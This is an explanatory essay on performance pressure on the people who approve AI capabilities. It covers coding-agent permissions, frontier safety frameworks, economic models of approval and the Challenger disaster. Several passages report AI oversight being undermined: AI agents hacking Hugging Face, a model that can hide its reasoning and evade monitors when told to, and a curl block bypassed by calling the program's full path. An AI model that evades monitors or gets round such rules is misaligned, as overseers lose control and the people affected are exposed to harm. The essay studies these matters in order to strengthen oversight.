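# Performance pressure on the people who approve AI capabilities

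## What does it mean to separate approving AI capabilities from using them?

Organisations that build or use AI systems have to decide, for example, which files a program may change, who may use a model with dangerous knowledge, and whether to sell a new model. Many organisations give these decisions to one group and the job of getting results to another. The approver is the person, team or automated check that decides what an AI system may do. The deployer is the person or team that uses or sells the system, and whose success depends on its performance, speed or revenue. Deployers tend to want more than the approver has granted, and they can usually say what they lose when the approver refuses. This pressure may lead approvers to permit more, over time, than the evidence of safety supports.

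Suppose a software company's engineers use a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code on its own. At first the agent may only edit files in one project folder. After a month the engineers want it to have internet access so it can install software libraries and read current documentation. Later they want it to query the production database, which holds live customer orders, because that is where the bugs show up. The company's security team decides whether to allow each of these, so it is the approver, and the engineers are the deployer. The permitted set is everything the agent may do on a given day.

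Approving a capability can allow an agent to do more than the request form lists. An agent with network access can download a library, but it can also send the company's source code to a stranger. If the same agent also gets access to the database, it can send out customer records, which neither permission alone would have allowed.

Commercial coding agents have settings for these steps. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes one profile that lets its coding agent, Codex, write inside the project's folders and temporary directories. Another profile, with "danger" in its name, removes the local sandbox (the walled-off area in which the agent runs). Network access is a separate switch, and OpenAI warns that outbound access is unrestricted if an engineer turns it on without the accompanying filter.

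A rule that forbids an AI capability may not fully block it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an administrator can forbid curl, a common command for fetching things from the web. But according to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, the rule matches the command only as the agent normally writes it and misses the same program called by its full path. The rule alone therefore does not cut the agent off from the network.

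### Why organisations split the roles

Separation of duties is much older than computing. In a well-run accounts office, the clerk who pays the invoices does not also check the bank statement, because one person doing both could steal money and hide the theft. Splitting the work means that fraud takes two people and that a second person can catch honest mistakes, so it is useful even when nobody suspects the clerk. Similarly, an engineer who wants database access at six in the evening on release day may be honest and still be the wrong person to decide whether to grant it.

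The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom make a more general argument in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of one far better than the other. If the employer pays a bonus for the results it can measure, the worker moves effort to that task. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores drill their pupils for the test. Now suppose the two tasks are output and safety. In the simplest version of the argument, an hour on either task takes the same effort. Let an extra hour on output add *a* to the worker's pay and an extra hour on safety add *b*. Pay will motivate the worker to put effort into both only if *a* = *b*. If the employer cannot measure safety, *b* is close to zero, and any real bonus for output draws effort away from safety until only the care the worker would take unpaid is left.

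The employer can respond by weakening the bonus for output, which reduces output. Or it can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that a strong bonus in the first job does not pull effort away from the second. This is the case for a separate approver, because it is easy to count features shipped per week but not breaches prevented.

However, the argument holds only if the approver's own pay and prospects don't depend on the deployer's results. If the head of security reports to a vice-president whose bonus depends on the release date, the company has separated the roles on its organisation chart without changing the incentive to approve.

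### Four forms of widening

Widening is any change that allows more than before. The simplest form is a new permission, such as when the security team turns on network access for every engineer's agent. Someone requests the change, someone approves it, and it appears in a settings file.

An exception lets one case depart from a rule that still applies to the others. For example, a company might keep its production database off limits to agents but allow the payments team to have its agent run one script against it during release week. In Codex, administrators can write rules that allow particular commands to run outside the sandbox, forbid them, or have Codex ask first. OpenAI says such rules are often better than granting broad access, but it advises teams that generally need a different boundary to change the default rather than rely on one-off exceptions. Both recommendations are sensible,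 but neither specifies how many exceptions a team should make before changing the default.

Approvers can also loosen an existing rule or threshold. In *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI describes its own Codex set-up, which allows expected internet destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Suppose the software company starts with the same policy and then drops the approval requirement, so that the agent may visit any site not on the blocked list. The agent already had network access, but it can now reach far more of the internet without approval.

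Weaker checking under an unchanged rule is the hardest form to see. Suppose a person must approve every query to the production database. Before each query, the agent sends a permission prompt, which is a request for approval. In March, an engineer reads each query carefully. By June, under the same rule, the engineer gets eighty prompts a day and clicks yes on each after two seconds.

Changing who reviews approval requests can also widen or narrow what an AI is allowed to do, depending on what each reviewer lets through. Codex lets a company send these requests to a person or to an automatic reviewer, and OpenAI has turned on the automatic reviewer in its own set-up. An automatic reviewer that examines every command may well catch more than a tired engineer does.

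### Who the approvers are at AI developers

For a single action by a coding agent, the approver is often the user. Anthropic's Claude Code has rules that allow a tool, forbid it, or make the agent ask before using it, and the program checks the prohibitions first. If an engineer writes the rules and also answers the prompts, the approver and deployer are the same person.

A customer's administrator can separate approval from use. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can change during a session, so only a requirement takes the decision away from the engineer. An administrator can also list the permission profiles that users may choose. Codex then blocks every profile not on the list, including any that OpenAI adds in later versions.

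Some approvers are programs. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), an AI model in the Chrome browser called the User Alignment Critic reviews an agent's proposed actions and vetoes those that do not fit what the user asked for, while payments, social media posts and the use of credentials need the user's own confirmation. The team that decides how strict such a program is may have bonuses at stake, even though the program itself does not.

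Launch reviewers decide whether to release whole models and products. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, and Google puts applications built on those models through separate expert reviews and forums. Google's description of the Launch Review forum doesn't include who its members are or whom they answer to.

Developers have published policies, called frontier safety frameworks, that link the most dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. The three best-known frameworks assign final approval differently.

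Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Whoever makes that decision is also responsible for the company's revenue. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and may decide without the group's participation.

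Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, responsible for approving the company's periodic Risk Reports and the development or deployment plans that follow. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, normally hear of the decision afterwards. They must also approve the report when the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Requiring extra approval makes sense here because a company in a race would find this argument the most convenient.

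Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision on remaining risk to "the appropriate governance function", without naming an office or a person.

Boards oversee the executives. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced that the committee would become independent, with the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair, and that company leadership would brief it on major releases. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) stresses a further protection that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when OpenAI restructured. In safety and security decisions, directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

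| Approver | What they decide | Do they answer to someone with a launch target? |
|---|---|---|
| User of a coding agent | Single actions | Usually has the target personally |
| Customer's administrator | Which permissions users may choose | Depends on the customer |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Model releases | Not public |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends, does not decide | Yes, the chief executive or a designee |
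| OpenAI's chief executive or designee | Final decision on deployment | The chief executive has the target |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports and deployment plans | The chief executive has the target; the officer is on the staff |
| Google DeepMind's "governance function" | Whether remaining risk is acceptable | Not public |
| Boards of OpenAI and Anthropic | Reversal at OpenAI; approval in set cases at Anthropic | No, though directors also oversee the company's finances |

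At OpenAI and Anthropic, no approver below the board is clearly outside the chief executive's chain of command, and the boards do not sign off on most releases.

Power to change the framework matters as much as power over a launch, because whoever can rewrite a threshold can loosen it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides, but the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, and the board's safety committee oversees material changes to it. For deployment decisions, it refers back to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach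 in May.

The frameworks also include ways to loosen their own limits. As an exception, Google DeepMind may skip its usual capability assessment for a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. The laboratory also sets alert thresholds a little below the dangerous level to give early warning. If a model crosses a threshold but staff judge the dangerous level still distant, they may move the threshold. OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

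OpenAI's arrangements are changing. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dates back to 2023. Also in August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and passed its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated news summary.

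### When widening is a problem

A growing permitted set proves nothing by itself, as OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company shrank its permitted set by pausing research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time, letting some resume under tighter isolation and holding others back, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

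On September 3 OpenAI greatly widened access to GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability, by releasing it broadly. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports monitoring of all the model's tool use outside the company, stronger resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), and roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also says that Astra is better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to. Because the danger increased while most of the safeguards improved and one became less reliable, the release can't be judged by counting permissions or safeguards.

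Even a clearly looser rule can have a good reason behind it. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval to six months because, it said, rushed testers do poorer work. The longer interval lets a model go longer without a test, but testers who aren't rushed may also find more. We can't tell from the rule change alone which effect is larger.

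Approvers can also be too strict. A security team that is blamed for every breach but never for delays has good reason to say no. If it never allows network access, engineers will copy documentation across by hand or run the agent on their own laptops, where the team can't monitor it. If the team later allows access, it may only be correcting its original mistake. Anthropic makes a related argument about whole companies: if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing this, and it says the situation has not yet arisen, but the argument could still be right.

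Drift is the harmful kind of widening, in which the permitted set grows in ways that better evidence or safeguards do not justify. Finding it requires comparing the permitted set at two dates, along with what the approver knew and which safeguards were in place at each. If the knowledge and safeguards improved enough to justify the additions, the deployers' pressure did no harm, however hard they pushed. If they did not, the next step is to determine whether pressure was the cause, by asking whether the same approver would have refused with the same evidence and nobody waiting for the answer. Drift can also happen for reasons that have little to do with deployers. For example, two people might leave the security team, and those who remain might read less of each request.

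## Why might the permitted set grow even when approvers act in good faith?

The permitted set may outgrow the evidence for its safety even when the approver is honest, well staffed and has no bonus tied to the launch. Part of the explanation is arithmetic, and the rest comes from economists who study what happens when one party has the power to approve and another picks the options or runs the tests. They usually call these parties the principal and the agent, but "agent" already means a kind of program here, so this section uses "approver" and "deployer" instead.

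### Requests mostly go one way

The permitted set can grow because people argue for adding capabilities, but usually nobody argues for removing them. For example, an engineer whose coding agent can't reach a website will ask for access. When the project is over, nobody on the team gains anything by asking the security team to revoke it.

A small invented example shows how much this matters. Let S(t) be the number of permissions in quarter t. Each quarter deployers make q requests, the approver grants a share a of them, and the company removes a share r of the permissions it already has. Then

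S(t+1) = (1 − r)S(t) + qa.

Suppose a company starts with 100 permissions. Its engineers make 40 requests a quarter, the security team grants 90% of them, and the company removes 2% of existing permissions each quarter. In the first quarter it adds 36 permissions and removes 2. After eight quarters it has about 354 permissions.

A much stricter security team would slow this growth less than one might expect. If it granted only 45% of requests, the company would still have about 219 permissions after two years. To keep the total at 100, the team would have to grant only 5% of requests, or remove 36% of existing permissions every quarter.

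| Approval rate | Removal rate per quarter | Permissions after eight quarters | Level at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 354 | 1,800 |
| 45% | 2% | 219 | 900 |
| 90% | 10% | 248 | 360 |
| 45% | 10% | 146 | 180 |
| 5% | 2% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 36% | 100 | 100 |

The last column is qa/r, the size at which removals equal additions. With a 2% removal rate, the permitted set would take more than eight years to grow halfway from 100 to 1,800.

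Each of the 36 new permissions may deserve approval on the day the team grants it, so this growth alone is not drift. But a permission can remain after the reason for it ends, for example when the company changes suppliers and its agents can still log in to the old supplier's website. Approvers also normally judge one request at a time, so they can miss risks that arise when permissions are combined. A hundred permissions make 4,950 pairs, and 354 make more than 62,000. Most of those pairs are surely harmless, but an agent with both database access and network access could send data outside the company.

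Refusals are also less final than approvals, because engineers can resubmit a refused request but hardly anyone resubmits an approved one. Suppose the security team catches a bad request 80% of the time, and an engineer resubmits it after each refusal. If each review is independent, the chance of approval within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The true figure should be lower, because reviewers remember what they recently refused.

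The formula assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate. The set stops growing without any effort from the approver if the engineers eventually have everything they need, but not if every new tool gives them new things to ask for.

### How much should a sensible approver permit?

The calculation takes the approval rate as given. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, the economists Armstrong and Vickers (2010) work out what an approver should allow. They were originally interested in merger policy, where a competition authority sees the merger a firm proposes but not the others it could have proposed.

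In this model, each project has a value u to the deployer and a value v to the approver. The approver fixes the permitted set in advance. The deployer then sees which projects happen to be available and carries out the permitted one with the highest u. The approver can check the chosen project but doesn't know what the alternatives were and can't pay the deployer to choose differently.

Suppose engineers want their agent to track down a bug. It could query the live customer database, which is quick (u = 0.9) but barely worth the risk to the approver (v = 0.1), or use an anonymised copy, which is slower (u = 0.5) but much safer (v = 0.6). If the approver permits both, the engineers will query the live database. If the approver forbids the live query, they will use the copy if one exists. If there is no copy, the bug stays and the approver loses the 0.1 that the live query would have provided.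 Forbidding the live query is therefore better for the approver whenever the chance that a copy exists is above one in six, because 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1.

A loose permitted set lets the deployer pick its favourite project when a better one was available, while a tight set sometimes means that nothing gets done. Armstrong and Vickers prove that, as long as the deployer sometimes has a choice of projects, the approver should forbid some that it would prefer to no project at all. The approver loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is only just worth having, and doing so sometimes pushes the deployer towards one that is worth a lot.

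Their working version of 2008 solves one case in a single formula. Suppose the approver cares only about v, that u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that v is independent of u and equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The number of available projects is random (it follows a Poisson distribution) with an average of μ. Then the approver should permit a project only if

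v ≥ μu / (4 + μu).

The bar rises with u, so it is highest for the projects the deployer wants most, because the deployer would choose those over something better for the approver. The bar also rises with μ, the average number of projects available to the deployer. A project with u = 1 must be worth at least 0.5 to the approver when μ is four, and at least 0.75 when μ is twelve.

The formula predicts that the approver gets stricter as projects multiply, but the permitted set can still grow. As μ, the average number of projects, rises from four to twelve, the share that pass falls from about 35% to 23%, while the average number that pass doubles from 1.4 to 2.8. It also follows that an approver who keeps last year's rule while the deployer's options increase becomes too lenient.

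The model can also represent an approver who sympathizes with deployers. This approver values a project at v + αu, where α is the weight it puts on the deployer's gains. The higher α is, the larger the share of projects the approver should permit. With two projects available on average, the bar for a project with u = 1 is a third when α = 0. When α = 0.5, the bar is zero for every project. A positive α isn't corrupt, because the company does benefit when its engineers work faster. But an approver who comes to identify more with the deployers will permit more, and will think this is right.

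Armstrong and Vickers get a different result when the deployer has to work to find projects. The approver may then permit some projects that are bad for it, to keep the deployer looking. With the same spread of values, α = 0 and no cost to waiting, the approver should accept a loss of up to 0.52 on a project with u = 1 if the search cost is 0.3 per project. If the search cost is 0.1, the approver should require a gain of at least 0.49 on the same project. This is a reasonable argument for generosity, but it is weaker where ideas are easy to find and try, as they are for engineers with good coding agents.

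This analysis only partly fits an AI company. It assumes that the approver can't see the alternatives to a proposed project, which is realistic because a security team rarely knows what else the engineers could have done. But it also assumes that the approver can tell what the project is worth, which fits badly because the risk of a new capability is usually in dispute. The approver also has to stick to the rule after announcing it, which is harder than it sounds.

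### Sticking to a refusal

Suppose the approver has forbidden the live query, and the engineers then say that no anonymised copy exists. If they are right, the approver now prefers the query to nothing, by 0.1 to 0. Armstrong and Vickers point out that an approver who can't commit to the rule will then be tempted to widen the set. The engineers can anticipate this, so they have a reason to say there is no copy even when there is one.

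Li (2023) models an extreme case of this in *Full Discretion is Inevitable*. In each round, the approver announces a permitted set, and the deployer either picks an available project from it or waits. The approver can't bind itself about later rounds. If the deployer is patient enough, the only possible outcome is that the approver permits everything from the first day. Any restriction would give the deployer a reason to wait until the approver concluded that the permitted projects weren't available and gave in, so the approver avoids the delay by permitting everything at once. With values of 0.5 and 0.9, the deployer is patient enough if a project keeps more than 56% of its value over one round of waiting. If a round is a week, most engineering teams would qualify.

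I don't think the title is justified for AI companies, though. Li considers only projects that the approver prefers to nothing, so the argument gives no reason to accept a capability that the approver expects to do net harm. The order of moves also matters. Li mentions work by Vasundhara Mallick and Ece Teoman in which the deployer proposes a project and the approver accepts or rejects it. Under some conditions, their approver can do as well as one who can commit. Requests for AI permissions usually follow that order.

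Li also shows that an approver with the power to commit could start with only the projects it likes best, then add the next-best group after a wait too long for any deployer to hold out. If the approver is patient, this works almost as well as knowing every available project. A permitted set that grows in steps can therefore be a good plan, as long as the approver sets the schedule in advance and doesn't speed it up when people complain. Frontier safety frameworks are partly attempts at this kind of commitment, but the commitment is weak where the executives who must follow a framework can also rewrite it.

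### Signing without deciding

The argument so far assumes that the approver understands each request. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, drop that assumption. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company can give its security team full formal authority while its engineers hold the real authority.

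In their model, the approver studies the possible projects and learns what they are worth with probability E. The deployer learns it with probability e. Both can raise their chances by working harder. If the approver is informed, it picks the project it prefers. If only the deployer is informed, the approver accepts the deployer's proposal. The deployer therefore has its way on its own say-so with probability

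(1 − E)e.

With e at 0.9, this happens 18% of the time if E is 0.8, and 72% of the time if E drops to 0.2. The approver signs in either case, so the records would look much the same.

In the model, an uninformed approver has good reason to sign, because the deployer's proposal is on average better than doing nothing and an alternative the approver hasn't studied might be worse. It also makes sense to study less when the deployer has similar aims or has already done the research. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority towards the subordinate, and both are familiar in software companies. A reviewer with 40 hours a quarter can spend an hour on each of 40 requests, but only 15 minutes on each of 160.

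Aghion and Tirole see some benefit in the shift. Deployers who expect the approver to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, so a company may gain from an approver who is too busy to interfere. They even argue that, in a sense, the best organisations always run overloaded. A strict approver may also learn less, because when the two sides want very different things, a subordinate does better to withhold information that would help the boss investigate. For example, an engineer who expects a refusal has little reason to explain where the risks are.

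Much depends on the basic model's assumption that the deployer's favourite project never makes the approver worse off than doing nothing. That is reasonable for choosing investments but doubtful for approving AI capabilities. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would make the approver worse off, and the deployer can produce evidence that the approver can verify, an uninformed approver can refuse to sign until that evidence rules out the harmful projects. Its formal authority then gives it some influence even though it has studied nothing itself. The approver can rely on a network log showing that an agent can't reach outside addresses, but not on an engineer's opinion that the agent is unlikely to try.

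The model explains who decides at a given time, but it doesn't by itself imply that the permitted set will grow. The set grows only if E falls over the years, either because requests multiply faster than reviewers or because reviewers conclude from a clean record that close reading is a waste of time.

### When the deployer decides when to stop testing

An approver who reads everything carefully still depends on whoever runs the tests. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a deployer who pays for tests, shares all the results, and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The approver gains if the product is good and loses if it is bad. The paper's main application is drug approval.

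Suppose approving a safe capability is worth 1 to the approver and approving an unsafe one is worth −9. The approver breaks even when it is 90% confident of safety, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. If the deployer can ask only once, and the approver must answer yes or no, the deployer will test until confidence reaches exactly 90% and then ask, because more testing could only lower its chance of approval. If the results are bad enough before then, it gives up.

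The approver has no reason to refuse, so it says yes, but it has gained nothing from the testing. In the limiting case where tests are free and instant, a deployer that starts with 100 capabilities, half of them safe, obtains about 56 approvals. These cover all 50 safe capabilities and between five and six unsafe ones. The approver gains 50 from the safe capabilities and loses 50 on the unsafe ones. The deployer achieves this without hiding or faking any results, just by choosing when to stop testing.

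The outcome changes if the approver can send the request back for more tests. Henry and Ottaviani prove that the approver will then demand more than break-even confidence, because it benefits from extra evidence and doesn't pay for it. The deployer, facing a higher bar, gives up sooner when results are poor. If the approver can also commit to a bar before testing starts, it will generally choose one between break-even and that higher bar, to keep the deployer from giving up so early. This commitment makes both sides better off.

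In all three arrangements, the bar for approval stays the same throughout testing, so Henry and Ottaviani offer no support for the idea that standards must slip as testing goes on. But the bar does depend on the arrangement, and a company can shift from one arrangement to another. An approver at an AI company can normally ask for another round of tests. If the results arrive the day before launch, however, it has to decide on the evidence it has. It may then approve at break-even, even though it would have insisted on more a month earlier and the written standard hasn't changed.

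A larger permitted set might be for the best. Henry and Ottaviani find that when tests are expensive or delay is costly, total welfare is highest if the deployer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request for approval. Approvers with more power reject too many good products or discourage deployers from testing them. A company in a race loses a lot by waiting, so this is an argument for speed. But Henry and Ottaviani's total includes only the deployer's and the approver's gains, so harm to people outside the company from an unsafe release counts only as far as the approver treats it as its own loss.

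Henry and Ottaviani assume that the deployer and the approver see the same test results. That is a generous assumption for an AI company, where the team that wants the launch may know about runs that the approver never sees. They say their conclusions would still hold if the deployer kept the test results private but could prove them, provided the approver could observe how long the testing lasted. An approver who sees the five best evaluations out of twenty, and doesn't know about the other fifteen, is in a worse position than any approver in their paper.

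### A bar that falls after bad results

McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, proves that the best possible standard can fall over time even without capture or fatigue. The setting is close to Henry and Ottaviani's. The deployer runs the tests, bears more of the cost and can quit at any time, and both sides see the results. But here the approver can commit to a standard that depends on how the testing has gone.

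Suppose, with invented figures, that the break-even point is still 90% and the approver starts by asking for 97% confidence. Early tests go badly, and confidence drops from 60% to 40%. The deployer now has little hope of reaching 97% and is about to quit, which would leave the approver with nothing. If the approver lowers the bar to 95%, the deployer will carry on. That is still above the break-even point, so the approver is better off than if it had held firm.

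McClellan shows that the best rule is a smooth version of this. The bar stays fixed until the deployer would otherwise quit. It then falls just enough to keep the tests going, and falls again only when the evidence reaches a new low. It never rises, even if results improve. The approver stops the process and rejects at a fixed lower limit. An approver who ran and paid for the tests itself would keep one bar throughout, so the bar falls only because the approver depends on a deployer who might quit.

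Slow approvals are therefore wrong more often. An approval at 97% confidence is wrong 3% of the time, compared with 5% at 95% confidence. The approver knowingly accepts this, and in this version of the model it never approves when it expects a loss.

A company can end up requiring less evidence without noticing if it lets deployers retake a test. Suppose a product passes when the evidence reaches +10 points and fails at −6. After a failure, the deployer starts a new trial and needs 10 more points to pass, which brings the total to +4. The rule for each trial is unchanged, but the evidence needed overall has dropped from 10 to 4. McClellan uses this to explain why regulators approve some drugs after an earlier trial has failed. For an AI model, the old failure may be weak evidence about the new version if the developer rebuilt the safeguards between tests, but the six lost points still count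 if it only ran the test again.

The bar can also fall from one applicant to the next, which is closer to how a company's permitted set widens. McClellan reports that an earlier version of the paper had two deployers with related projects and poor prospects. After rejecting the first, the approver should lower the bar for the second, because the first failure has discouraged the second deployer. The example is Alzheimer's drugs, for which the US Food and Drug Administration proposed easier trial requirements in 2018 after a long run of failures.

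But the paper also includes a case in which the approver's standard tightens. Suppose the deployer privately knows something about the product before testing starts. The approver may then offer a fast track, with a low bar for deployers who say they are confident. If the evidence falls to a set failure level, the deployer has to meet a higher bar. This discourages deployers from pretending to be confident. But to give deployers with doubts a reason to admit them, the approver may have to approve some of their products at an expected loss.

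Whether this excuses lowering the bar at an AI company depends on whether the deployer would otherwise quit. A deployer might quit over a small permission. An engineer who has to spend two weeks proving that a tool is safe may drop the idea, and an approver who wants useful tools should take that into account. I find it much harder to believe that this would happen with a frontier model. A developer that has spent a fortune on training won't abandon the model over one bad evaluation, so the approver doesn't need to lower the bar to keep the developer testing. McClellan's argument doesn't justify lowering it in that case, or when the results are fine and only the schedule is bad.

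### Taking permissions back

In both of these papers an approval is final, and Henry and Ottaviani say explicitly that the decision is irreversible. If approvals are never withdrawn, the permitted set grows almost automatically, even under a constant standard. If the company with 100 permissions never removed any and kept adding 36 a quarter, it would have 388 after two years.

In a later paper, *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022), learning continues after approval, and approval is withdrawn once enough bad news has built up. The permitted set can therefore shrink as well as grow. OpenAI's decision to pause research runs after its agents hacked Hugging Face looks like such a withdrawal, although one piece of news was enough. An approver who expects to be blamed for the next breach may take permissions away without waiting for bad news.

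Most permissions never cause a major incident. Someone has to look for smaller signs of trouble, such as an agent that keeps trying addresses it has no reason to visit, and the deployers who would notice them first are the people who asked for the access. A permission that no team has used since last spring causes no incidents, so an approver who withdraws permissions only after bad news will leave it in place.

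## How can justified widening be told from drift?

Approvers often widen the permitted set because past uses have led to no known incidents. This clean record is evidence of safety, but it is usually much weaker evidence than people think.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose the software company's agent has run 300 queries on the production database without an incident. If each query had a 1% chance of causing one, independently of the others, the chance of 300 clean queries in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate above 1% would therefore make this record surprising. In general, after n comparable uses with no incidents, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this gives

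p ≈ 3/n.

A bound of 1% is still high for an agent that makes eighty queries a day, since that rate would mean about four incidents in a five-day week. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean queries, which would take more than a year. The true rate may be far lower, and the security team may have other reasons to think so, such as knowing that the agent's account can only read data.

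NASA had flown the space shuttle 24 times without losing one before Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% by the engineers' estimate and nearly 100% by the managers'. The clean record therefore gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure, which would have taken about 300,000 safe flights to support.

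The formula counts only comparable uses. If the agent has read the database 300 times and the engineers now want it to change records, n for the new permission is zero. When the vendor replaces the model behind the agent, the count starts again for any mistake that depends on the model. A change of users matters too, because a tool that caused no trouble among 20 of the company's engineers may cause trouble once customers can use it and some try to abuse it.

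Incidents can also go unnoticed. If the company detects only a share d of them, the bound on the true rate rises to 3/(nd). If d is 10%, the 300 clean queries are compatible with an incident rate as high as 10%. This is a serious problem for data theft, which a company may discover months later or never.

A record can stay clean because people change what counts as a failure. Turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines cracked during tests. According to Feynman, NASA seems to have started with the rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice as long as the engine being certified. US aviation regulators used the same rule and counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA first applied the rule to components instead of whole engines. It then let blades run for up to 1,375 seconds at full power, although it had already found cracks at that point. Finally, it counted only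 a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that the engines might be safe, because inspectors might find cracks before they grew dangerous. But the clean record was not evidence of this, because NASA had produced it by changing the definition of failure.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Challenger was lost because a seal failed in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was built in segments, and each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal in hot gas, the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traces how both came to accept damage to the rings.

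| Date | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a first ring by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the review for the next flight |
| 1982 | The second ring might not work as a backup | Reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted erosion up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
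| January 1985 | After a launch at 53°F, gas had passed some first rings and heat had reached a second ring | Called the risk acceptable |
| April 1985 | A first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | Put a constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 decision at least rested on a number that later flights could prove wrong, and the April 1985 flight did. NASA concluded that a leak check had missed a ring that never sealed, and raised the pressure used in the check. But the check blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. As NASA raised the pressure on that type of joint from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% to 88%.

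In December 1985, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. One of them, Brian Russell, later told the Commission that he had recommended this "because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch, an entry the responsible managers later called an error.

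In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. People see something they didn't expect, find a reason to accept it, and gradually come to regard it as normal. Vaughan describes three patterns that made the danger hard to see. Undamaged flights often followed damaged ones, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst damage happened in circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Erosion eventually became so common that it seemed to show that the booster was working as predicted. Reviewers asked whether new damage fell within past experience, but each flight they accepted extended that experience.

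Senior officials depended on the project's own engineers and managers for information, so they didn't stop this. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage reached the top-level review as a single page that didn't mention temperature.

Feynman, who served on the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan rejects the comparison, arguing that nobody thought they were gambling, because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced them that the shuttle was safe. Vaughan's account better explains why NASA halted flights for problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. If Vaughan is right, a company can't detect drift by asking its approvers whether they have lowered their standards, because they will sincerely believe they haven't.

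The evening before the Challenger launch, the forecast was for about 26°F. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the boosters had flown. One NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice but added that he wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol's managers then conferred off the call. A senior vice-president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice.

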